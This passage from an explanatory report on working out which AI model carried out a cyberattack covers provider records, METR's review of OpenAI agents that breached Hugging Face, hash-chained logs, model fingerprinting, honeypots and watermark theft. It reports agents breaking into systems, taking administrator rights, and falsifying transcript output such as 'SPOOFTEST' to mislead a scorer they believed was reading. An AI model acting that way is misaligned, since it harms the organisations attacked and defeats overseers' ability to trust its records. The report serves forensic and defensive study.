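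If a commercial provider had found this operator's account, its records would have proved that its model took part in the project. Journalists might then have blamed that model for the break-ins, even though the same records would have contained its refusals. The models that carried out the break-ins had no outside provider, so the evidence about them had to come from the operator's own systems.

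### How far to trust a provider's records

Provider records are usually the best evidence of the deployment, but the provider may delete the prompts within 30 days or may never have kept them. Investigators should therefore ask every plausible provider and reseller as soon as possible to preserve its records, even before they know which one served the model.

Usage data may be enough to check a recovered log against the provider's records, even without the prompts. Claude Code's local logs include token counts, so investigators who recover a session from a seized server can compare its times and counts with the provider's billing data. A single request for 2,000 tokens would match many accounts, but a sequence of several hundred requests would be very unlikely to match in both timing and token counts by chance. This check doesn't work for a self-hosted model, because no outside provider has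 billing data for it.

#### Searches that miss things

An honest provider can still give a wrong answer if its search is incomplete. After reporting three intrusions by its own models, Anthropic found that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others. The company then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts.

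OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face intrusion was also incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research model had exploited a weakness in the company's own software repository on 26 May, about six weeks earlier. OpenAI's researchers disclosed this at a security conference in August.

Besides asking which systems a search covered, investigators should ask for its dates and search terms. If they know of a genuine session from another source, they could also test whether the provider's search finds it.

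#### What the provider stands to gain

A provider has reasons to shape its account of an operation. It might play down its model's part to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, or exaggerate it to make the model look powerful and the security team look alert. An admission against the provider's interest is more credible than a claim that serves it, but the same statement can be both. For example, "Our model broke into 30 organisations" is a damaging admission that also advertises the model's abilities.

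Google is unusual because it can see some attacks from both the victim's side and the provider's. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) based its May report on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the part of the company that investigates break-ins for victims. This can link the victim's evidence to the provider's. But both sets of records then pass through one company, so a reader shouldn't count them as two independent sources.

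### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best way to test a provider's account is to let outsiders examine the records, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

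The researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were running on the unreleased research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, though they couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models.

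Before METR's finding, the public had only OpenAI's statement about which models took part. The finding is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the researchers couldn't run the research model themselves. Running it would have been one way to check that the right transcripts were labeled with its name.

#### Checking one record against another

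The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was too small. After the researchers pointed out its limits, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set.

To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. The rest was missing partly because the agents' computing environments had sometimes reset and erased recent entries.

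Any investigator with two overlapping records can run the same test. In the hospital case, they could pick 100 commands at random from the hospital's logs and look for each one in the attacker's session files. If ten are missing, about a tenth of the attack may have come from somewhere else, perhaps a second model.

#### False entries in genuine transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they had looked for ways to make the transcripts misreport what they had done. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST.

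All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. Its automated search missed some of them, including one by the agent that set up the message board. A more careful falsification would have been harder to detect, and METR found no sign of one but couldn't rule it out.

Agents may also have been able to change or delete messages on the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. METR thought a significant alteration was unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one.

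A provider's records can contain forgeries even if nobody at the company is dishonest. When the suspects are agents inside the provider's systems, its logs partly belong in the attacker's row of the custody table.

#### The limits of the invitation

OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May break-in and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some drafting and redaction decisions.

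Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, too much for people to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR said it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model. OALABS had faced the same problem of scale and had Claude write its log-sorting tool, although a sorting program is easier to check than a model's summary. A team with more time could give a sample of transcripts to a model from another company and compare the results.

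Even so, outside access helped. OpenAI produced a much larger set of transcripts because the researchers asked, and Anthropic found the transcripts that led to its fourth incident while preparing records for METR.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an uninvited investigation, reconstructed parts of the attack from traces on public services and published the data. OpenAI had no control over its scope, and anyone can repeat it. Public traces are less useful for identifying a model because they don't include the provider's account data and because the agents had tried to remove some of them.

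### Signed and append-only logs

A provider can make later changes to its records easy to detect. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string. A change to a single character produces a completely different string, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that give the same one. Each log entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

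hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose Northlake's log has 1,000 entries and somebody later alters entry 400. That entry's hash changes, which changes the hash of entry 401, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept the original final hash can see that the log has changed.

Someone other than Northlake has to hold that hash. If Northlake keeps the only copy, it can alter entry 400, recalculate everything after it and present a log that looks untouched. It could avoid this suspicion by publishing the latest hash every day, which would reveal nothing useful about its customers' prompts. Web browsers use public logs built on a related principle to check the certificates that identify websites.

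Northlake would digitally sign each day's hash with a secret key, and anyone could use the matching public key to confirm that the signature was Northlake's. Northlake couldn't then deny having issued that version of the log. But an intruder who stole the secret key could sign a false version, so the key should be on a separate system from the log.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or remove old ones. Some storage systems enforce this rule, and a chain of hashes lets outsiders check that the operator followed the rule. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the message board to another company every hour, METR could have tested whether agents changed older messages after gaining administrator rights.

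A provider can delete prompts after 30 days and still keep their hashes. If police later recover a full request from an attacker's server, investigators can hash it and look for a match. The two texts have to be identical down to the last character to match, including any instructions that the agent software added. Customers with zero-retention contracts might object, because somebody could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm the guess.

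#### True when written?

These methods protect an entry only after it enters the log. If an agent falsifies a command's output before the system records it, the hash will protect the false output, so the transcript with SPOOFTEST in it would pass every check.

The same is true of an entry that is accurate but misleading. Northlake's log might record a request made with the dental supplier's key at 02:14. The entry would be correct, and a valid chain would show that nobody had changed it since, but the supplier would still be innocent if someone had stolen the key and used it to send the request.

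A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If Northlake's test systems don't write to the main log, a search of that log will find no trace of an attack that its own agents ran from those systems, even though every hash matches. Investigators can discover the gap only from a record that somebody else kept, such as the hosting company's list of connections to Northlake's address.

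## Identifying a model from its text, code and behaviour

When no provider has records to check, investigators may have only what the model wrote and did. They can look for a *model fingerprint*, a statistical regularity in a model's text, code or behaviour that helps to recognise it. They can also look for a *watermark*, a statistical signal that a provider deliberately puts into a model's output.

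| Method | What investigators need |
|---|---|
| Classify text, code or actions | Samples from the attack, and comparable samples from every candidate model |
| Question a live system | A way to send prompts to the attacker's model and read its answers |
| Set a trap | A decoy computer that the attacker's agent chooses to enter |
| Test for a watermark | Enough text from the attack, and the provider's secret key or detection service |

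An investigator who arrives weeks after the attack has usually missed the chance to ask questions or set a trap.

### Prose and code

To build a classifier that identifies which model wrote a text, researchers give several models the same prompts and label each response with the model that produced it. A computer converts each response into numbers that reflect its wording and content, then learns which patterns of numbers go with which model. The classifier assigns an unlabelled text to the model whose patterns fit best. Almost any model could have written almost any sentence, so the classifier relies on how often each model produces particular wording or content.

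*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each response made little difference to its accuracy, so much of what distinguishes the models is which words they use rather than the order of those words.

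Closely related models were harder to tell apart. A classifier distinguishing between four sizes of Qwen2.5 was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. An investigator may therefore be able to name a model's family with more confidence than its version.

Comparison samples also go out of date. An attacker may use a newly released model version to write something unlike the classifier's training texts. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested this by changing both the subject matter and the model version. Their method identified the correct source 74 per cent of the time, 9 points better than the best competing method.

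Program code can also help identify the model that wrote it. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 32,000 C programs. Eight models each completed the same 4,000 programming tasks, which researchers created from 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given length. A classifier for five of the models was right 95.4 per cent of the time. Another distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6 per cent accuracy.

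These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy. The training and test programs came from the same templates, so the classifier had probably seen other versions of most test tasks. When Bisztray and colleagues tried entirely new tasks, it still recognised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they reported results for only those two models. For JavaScript, *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 per cent accuracy among 20 models, and cautions that the task will become harder if models' coding styles converge.

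A provider under suspicion could ask the narrower question of whether most of the recovered code came from its own model. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool for this called Anubis. It calculates how likely the target model would have been to write each sample, and uses those probabilities to judge the whole set. The test doesn't require samples from rival models, but it does require access to the target model's probabilities, which anyone can get if the model is open-weight. For Heron, the hospital's investigators would probably need Northlake to run the test.

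### Questioning a live model

If the hospital's attackers left a chatbot online to negotiate with their victims, investigators could choose what to ask it. That is a big advantage over working from text the attackers left behind.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that sends eight questions to an application, converts the questions and answers into numbers, and compares these with the numbers for known models. Some questions ask who made the model, and some mix several languages. Others are requests that most models refuse, which are useful because the wording of the refusal differs between models.

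The answers can help identify a model even when they are false. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so the false answer helped to tell the two apart.

The researchers tested 42 model versions inside simulated applications, whose instructions and settings differed from those in the training data. Accuracy was about 90 per cent after three questions and 95.3 per cent after all eight. The tool was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

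When the researchers left a model out of training and later added its fingerprint to the database, accuracy fell to 81 per cent. This test is closer to how an investigator would use such a tool, since new models come out more often than anyone would want to retrain the tool.

Modified models are a bigger problem. In a rerun of LLMmap reported in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), the tool ranked the correct original model first for only five of 22 suspect models, and in the top three for 11. An operator can also alter the model's answers. In the original LLMmap experiments, replacing the responses to two kinds of question cut accuracy by more than half, although the researchers largely recovered it by asking other kinds.

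If investigators seize a working agent, they can give it tasks as well as ask it questions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies the model inside a coding agent partly by which checks the agent runs after its last edit. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies the model by how the agent repairs failed commands, including when the agent claims to be a different model.

### Traps for AI agents

A *honeypot* is a decoy system built to attract attackers and record what they do. It has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to break in is worth studying.

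In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used a honeypot to distinguish AI agents from ordinary scripts and people. They put instructions addressed to a language model in places such as the login message. An ordinary script would ignore these instructions, but a person might follow them out of curiosity, so the researchers also measured how long each visitor took to respond. Their test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most scripts were just as fast, so response time helped only to rule out people.

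Over about three months ending in January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. These numbers are too old to indicate how common AI attackers are now.

Newer models recognise this trick. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to five models, and no agent gave its real name in 30 attacks. The agents identified the text as an attempt to manipulate them during the attack, and many concluded that they were in a trap.

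Disguising the question as a routine form worked much better than the hidden instructions. The researchers built decoy services that offered passwords and keys only to visitors who filled in a form stating which model they were running on. In a direct comparison of the two methods, the form obtained the right name in 14 of 15 attacks.

#### Names and writing style

The main experiment covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack. Of the 16,925 names the agents submitted, 7,854 (46 per cent) were not the name of the model that was running. Many of the wrong names belonged to models that providers no longer offer. In one of the traps, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, so an investigator who finds that name in a log learns almost nothing about which model was running.

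The researchers dealt with this by ignoring names on a list of discontinued models and obvious placeholders, then accepting the first plausible name that remained. That name was correct in 89 per cent of the attacks.

Two of the traps also required the agent to write short texts, such as a note explaining a planned change, before it could get the passwords. A classifier using only writing style identified the model in 36 to 54 per cent of attacks, depending on the trap and on whether the classifier had seen that kind of attack and agent software before. Guessing would have been right about 7 per cent of the time. Using style whenever the agent gave no plausible name raised overall accuracy to between 90 and 92 per cent.

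The researchers then told agents running on six models to give a false name. The share of stated names that were correct fell from 95 to 8 per cent, but the style classifier's accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. This test was easier for the classifier than the main experiment because it used fewer models and only one kind of attack, which the classifier had already seen.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues suggest believing a stated name only if the classifier has samples of that model's writing, and otherwise judging by style. This raised accuracy on agents that gave a false name from 8 to 79 per cent, but only because the classifier had no samples from the three models whose names were used. Someone trying to frame Northlake would choose the name Heron, which any good classifier would include, and the rule would accept it. Investigators should compare the name with the style every time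 and treat a mismatch as a warning.

#### The software around the model

Another of their traps identifies the agent software, or *harness*. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, each in its own way. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow command and whether they run several commands at once. To measure the wait, the trap holds a request open for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up. The trap identified the right harness, out of four possibilities, in 92 per cent of attacks. The result is weak evidence about the model, since Claude Code can run on DeepSeek's models.

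Agents may invent other details too. In *Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026), 2,400 simulated attackers, all running on one open-weight model, targeted a decoy industrial controller. When they had to identify themselves on a form, they made up companies such as "ABC Corporation". Dell'Omo and Voltani treat the agents' answers about their own software as accurate. But the forms contained nine different descriptions of that software, which is suspicious if every attacker used the same set-up, so some of the answers may have been guesses.

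### Recognising an agent by its actions

Investigators can also classify an agent's actions without asking it to write anything. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. They used a script to record clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses, and trained a classifier to recognise each model from these records. The classifier's F1 score falls when it misses a model or mistakes another for that model. The best score for a single model was 96 per cent, and the average for all 14 across the four sets of tasks was about 75 per cent.

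Timing was the strongest clue. Random pauses between actions made the results much worse, but training a new classifier on the delayed sessions largely restored them.

The agent software, or harness, mattered as much as the model. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than guessing when the same models used another. Training on both brought the score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) also found that some coding-agent harnesses largely determine what the model does next. An investigator who doesn't know the attacker's harness may therefore mistake a change of harness for a change of model.

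Research on browsing agents often tries to identify the whole product instead. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) distinguished seven agents from people and from one another by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three agent programs on the same model, so any differences had to come from the programs.

Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are closer to what investigators find after a break-in. In Trace, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions on a honeypot, but they tested only seven models, each from a different family, in a single attack scenario. Investigators should not expect that accuracy in a real case, where the attacker's target, instructions and software may all differ from those in the study.

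### When the true model is not a candidate

Most of these accuracy figures come from *closed-set* tests, in which the right answer is always one of the options. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) says most earlier research framed the problem this way. Real investigations are *open-set*, because the attacker may have used a model the classifier wasn't trained on.

Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent accurate among five candidates, including Heron, and it labels the code used in the hospital attack as Heron's. If its errors are spread evenly among the four wrong answers, it would label code from any other candidate as Heron's 1.25 per cent of the time. The result therefore favours Heron over each of the others by 0.95 / 0.0125, or 76 to 1.

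An answer of Heron is much weaker evidence against a sixth model. The classifier can only choose among its five names, so it would mislabel the sixth model's code. If that model resembles none of the five in particular, the classifier would choose Heron about 20 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.2, or 4.75. If the sixth model is a fine-tuned copy of Heron, the classifier might choose Heron 80 per cent of the time, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

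Let *u* be the probability, before anyone runs the classifier, that the true model is unlisted. Let *q* be the chance that the classifier labels an unlisted model's code as Heron's. If the five candidates share the remaining probability equally, then:

P(Heron given the label) = 0.95 × (1 − u)/5 ÷ [(1 − u)/5 + q × u]

| Starting probability that the model is unlisted | Probability of Heron if unlisted models resemble no candidate (q = 20%) | Probability of Heron if they resemble Heron (q = 80%) |
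|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 66% |
| 25% | 71% | 41% |
| 50% | 48% | 19% |

The classifier's advertised accuracy is 95 per cent in every row. But in the third row, if unlisted models resemble Heron, the code it labelled "Heron" is more likely to come from one of them (57 per cent) than from Heron (41 per cent).

One remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these". LLMmap has an extra step for this, which correctly judged whether a model was in the database just over 82 per cent of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried something similar by removing one model at a time from the training data. They then measured how often the classifier rated a random session from the missing model as less familiar than one from a known model. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

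The best result was 84 per cent, for GPT-5.4. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored 47 per cent on a set of Wikipedia questions, although it had been the easiest model to recognise on those questions when it was on the list, with an F1 score of 96 per cent. So a classifier can mistake a model it hasn't seen for another, even if it would easily recognise that model after seeing it.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier that was about 96 per cent accurate at telling 17 known image generators apart and often detected images from unknown ones. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of the known generators, whose images it assigned with high confidence to a related generator. If text classifiers behave similarly, a high confidence score won't rule out a modified copy of Heron as the source.

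### Watermarks

A watermark test avoids the list of candidates, because it looks for one provider's signal. A well-known design, which researchers call KGW, works while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time, and usually has several reasonable choices for the next one. The watermarking software works as follows:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding text to divide all possible tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division changes as the text goes on.
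2. It slightly raises the chance that the model will choose a green token.
3. Later, anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a text are green.

A reader sees nothing unusual, but watermarked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. If the green list always contains a fraction γ of the tokens, unmarked text should be about that fraction green. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test statistic is:

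z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation, if each token is green or red independently of the others.

Suppose γ is a half and a 200-token note from the hospital's attackers has 130 green tokens. An unmarked note of that length would have about 100 by chance, so z is 30 / √50, or 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked notes would score that high. A 20-token note with the same proportion of green tokens would have 13 and a z of only 1.3. About one in eight unmarked notes of that length would score at least that high.

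Code is harder to watermark than prose because a programming language's rules often leave only one sensible next token. An attacker can also run an open-weight model without the watermarking software. Finding no watermark is therefore weak evidence against any particular model.

#### Removing and imitating watermarks

A watermark is weaker evidence of a text's source than the tiny chance of an accidental match suggests. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an outsider without the key can learn enough about a watermark from a model's output to imitate it in other text. The same knowledge makes the watermark easier to remove.

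*DITTO* (2025) argues that most earlier work concentrated on learning and removing watermarks. Its main subject is imitating them, which it describes doing through distillation. If distillation can copy a watermark on purpose, it might also copy one by accident. A watermark in text from the wrong model could then have an innocent explanation, just as a wrong name can.

An attacker could plant a genuine watermark without imitating anything, by asking Heron for a harmless piece of code and pasting it into malware that another model wrote. Northlake's test would correctly attribute those lines to Heron, even though Heron had no part in the break-in. Investigators should record which file and lines contain the watermark, and ask whether the attack could have worked without those lines.

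### Short, edited and mixed samples

Evidence from a real intrusion is rarely as tidy as the material in these experiments, and a ransom note may be only a few sentences long. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy rose with the length of the text up to about 256 tokens, then began to level off. The first token alone gave about 50 per cent accuracy for chat models, but this probably reflects how chatbots usually begin an answer, and an attacker may have cut that part.

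Lugoloobi and colleagues found that identifying a model from browsing sessions also required a fair amount of activity, with an average F1 score of 27 per cent after ten actions, 56 after 50 and 72 after 100. Records like the 17,000 events from the Hugging Face intrusion may therefore be more useful than a note, provided investigators can reproduce the agent's software and task.

Editing removes only some of the clues. Sun and colleagues still got over 90 per cent accuracy after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. Summarising the responses lowered accuracy further, but it stayed well above chance. Deleting all the comments from the C programs lowered one classifier's accuracy from 92.7 to 85.5 per cent. Compiled malware, which computers run directly, has no comments. Bisztray and colleagues note that researchers have found human programmers' fingerprints in compiled programs,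 but these are weaker than in the original code.

Deliberate disguise may reduce a classifier's accuracy much more than routine editing does. Bisztray and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes designed to mislead two leading classifiers of human programmers succeeded 99 per cent of the time. They didn't test their own classifier this way, so its 95 per cent accuracy isn't evidence of how well it would work on code from an attacker who expected someone to analyse it.

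Mixed authorship causes a different kind of error, because an ordinary classifier gives a single name even when one model drafted a script, another corrected it and a person changed the last few lines. If investigators combine everything from an attack into one sample, the model that produced the most will probably mask the others. In the Hugging Face case, this could have hidden GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

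It is better to classify each file or session separately and look at the pattern. Suppose the hospital's investigators have 20 scripts, and the 95-per-cent-accurate classifier labels 12 as Heron's and eight as another model's. If Heron wrote all 20 and the errors were independent, the chance of eight or more mistakes would be about three in a million. Two models may have written the scripts, or one unlisted model that resembles both. The errors could also share a cause, such as a template the attacker used for those eight scripts.

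Before entering a fingerprint in their matrix, investigators can measure how informative it is on similar material. They could have each candidate model write scripts for the same job, using the attacker's agent software if they know it, and shorten and edit the results to resemble the evidence. If the classifier attributes 60 per cent of Heron's scripts and 15 per cent of a rival's to Heron, the likelihood ratio is 4. They should use this ratio to compare those two models, even if the classifier's published accuracy implies 76. They should also test a few models that the classifier has never seen, including a modified copy of Heron, to get a realistic value for *q*.

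## Testing whether the evidence was planted

Investigators who measure a likelihood ratio on their own test scripts are assuming that nobody tampered with the scripts from the attack. An attacker who wants to frame Northlake will imitate the traces that analysts find most convincing, so even a marker that hardly ever appears by accident may have been planted. The investigators also need to estimate how likely someone was to plant it.

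### A forged header at the Winter Olympics

In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It hit the Games' network, two ski hotels, a supplier of software to ski resorts, and the IT company Atos in France, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

Security firms that compared the code with older malware disagreed about whose it was. Some saw similarities with Chinese groups, others with Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* suggested that these mixed similarities might themselves be a sign of a false flag.

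The strongest clue was in the wiper, the component that destroyed files. Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky compared its deletion routine with one from Lazarus. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the Lazarus version also renamed and deleted each file, so the analysts called this a weak link. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes a much better match that they found next. The wiper's Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build, was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. The record lists the tools used to build the program. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding that the header matched no other file known to the company, harmless or malicious.

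Kaspersky's preliminary conclusion was that Lazarus had done it. But the motive and some of the methods its researchers saw at a compromised site in South Korea didn't fit, so they re-examined the Rich header. A genuine Rich header has to match the rest of the program, because the same tools produce both. One researcher, Igor Soumenkov, noticed a mismatch, and the team then checked each feature by hand and confirmed that the header didn't match the wiper's code. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* concludes that someone had forged it to match the Lazarus fingerprint.

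This discredited the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the attackers. Kaspersky noted that the attackers and Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had both used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, but it still called the attribution an open question. That was sensible, since anyone can use either company. On 19 October 2020, Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a statement cited in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

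The header was persuasive because it was so rare, and its rarity also made it worth copying.

### Why deception usually works

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that strengthening a belief the target already holds is far easier than changing it. People tend to explain away whatever contradicts their expectations. He gives an example from the Second World War, when British intelligence controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one so that the others would look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatantly he misbehaved.

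Heuer also cites a study by Barton Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases in which someone tried it, and in 79 per cent of the cases the deceiver exploited what the target already believed. The success rate may be too high, because historians are more likely to write about a deception that worked than one that nobody noticed. Someone planting a model's name would likewise do best to choose one the investigators already suspect, such as a popular commercial model that was recently in the news, so investigators should not be reassured when a marker fits their expectations.

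Heuer describes research in which people decided whether to trust a doubtful report, then either ignored it completely or treated it as certain. An analyst who thinks a log is 80 per cent likely to be genuine may later reason as if it were definitely genuine. People are also more confident in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger amount that contains contradictions. This helps a forger who controls a server, because they can make everything on it consistent.

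Exposing a forgery may not undo its effect. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. Even after learning this, they continued to judge their ability by that feedback. In the hospital case, investigators who discover that the session log is false may still suspect Northlake because they have spent a week working out how the attacker might have used its service. Heuer suggests rethinking such a problem from scratch, though he knew of no experiment showing that this works. Investigators could try this by giving the remaining evidence to a colleague who has never seen the log.

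### ACH-CD: asking how often the evidence appears anyway

In ordinary ACH, analysts judge how likely each hypothesis is in the light of the evidence. Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer (2004), the MITRE researchers who used the krypton example, argue in *Midway Revisited* that this step doesn't make analysts consider how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this gap by producing evidence that usually accompanies an activity but can also exist without it. For example, a country with no enrichment programme might release krypton on purpose as a cheap way to deter its neighbours.

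Their version, ACH-CD (the letters stand for counter-deception), makes two changes:

1. The list includes hypotheses in which an adversary is hiding something or faking it, as well as one called "Other".
2. For each item of evidence and each hypothesis, analysts estimate two probabilities: that they would see the item if the hypothesis were true, and that they would see it if the hypothesis were false.

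Software can then use the likelihood ratios to sort possible observations into those a deceiver has to hide, those a deceiver might want to fake, and those that make no difference. Investigators can use the list to decide what to look for next.

The changes are smaller than they may appear. Heuer had already suggested filling each cell with the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. If the list of hypotheses covers every possibility, the probability of the evidence when a hypothesis is false is the average of its probabilities under the rival hypotheses, weighted by how likely each rival is. The important change is therefore to add deception to the list, because otherwise that average leaves out the possibility that someone faked the evidence.

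#### The Midway example

Stech and Elsässer illustrate the method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to invade Midway Island and destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to its defence. But the Americans had worked out more than 90 per cent of the plan, partly by breaking Japanese codes. While their carriers waited near Midway, they sent false radio traffic to suggest that the ships were still in the south-west Pacific.

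Japan intercepted many carrier signals from the south-west Pacific but didn't see a carrier there after 17 May. Stech and Elsässer started with a 9 per cent probability of an ambush and a 70 per cent probability of the response that Japan expected. As they added the evidence available to Japan at the time, the probability of an ambush rose to 10 per cent in April, 70 per cent in May and 98 per cent by 3 June. To raise the probability from 9 to 98 per cent, the evidence as a whole had to favour an ambush by about 500 to 1.

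Those figures are a poor test of the method because the researchers chose the probabilities themselves, 62 years after the battle and knowing who had won. Their simpler comparison also shows little difference between the two versions of ACH. Ten items favoured an ambush and seven counted against it under ordinary ACH, compared with nine and seven under ACH-CD. Either version would have given the Japanese planners a reason to take the ambush seriously.

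The example does, however, show a pattern that can expose planting. Japan had a carrier's radio signals, which the Americans could easily fake, but lacked the sightings that should have accompanied them, which would have been much harder to fake.

#### One false item or a campaign

Stech and Elsässer also distinguish *local* from *global* deception. Local deception includes a dishonest informant inventing one report for money, but also honest faults, such as a broken sensor missing something. Global deception is a coordinated effort by the adversary, so it should affect many observations in a consistent way, though a single report may look the same in either case.

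When files name the wrong model, where and how consistently the name appears can help investigators tell a model's error from planted evidence. An open-weight model that sometimes misidentifies itself as Heron will probably do so irregularly, perhaps in four of 20 scripts and under two or three version names. A person planting the name is more likely to use it consistently, but only in places they can edit. If Heron's name appears in every file on the seized server but nowhere else, the investigators should suspect that a person planted it. An automatic setting could also add the name to every file, so they should check the agent software before deciding.

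### How much a marker is worth if someone may have planted it

Suppose the investigators find a request tag naming Heron in the attacker's files. The calculation needs three probabilities:

- *a* is the chance of finding the tag if the attacker really used Heron.
- *f* is the chance that it would appear by accident if the attacker used something else.
- *d* is the chance that someone planted it if the attacker used something else. A planted tag is always present.

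If the attacker didn't use Heron, the tag can appear in two ways. Someone plants it, with probability *d*, or nobody plants it and it appears by accident, with probability (1 − *d*) × *f*. The likelihood ratio in favour of Heron is therefore:

*a* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*)

The denominator is at least *d* and *a* is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*d*. If the chance of planting is 10 per cent, no marker of this kind can favour Heron by more than 10 to 1, however rarely it appears by accident.

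Suppose the marker has a 0.8 probability of appearing if the suspected model was used (*a*) and a 0.001 probability of appearing by chance if it wasn't (*f*). With no risk of planting, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. If there is a 0.1 probability that someone would plant the marker when the model wasn't used (*d*), the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.1009, or about 7.9. Even if the marker were a thousand times less likely to appear by chance, the ratio would rise only to about 8.

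#### Several markers from one planter

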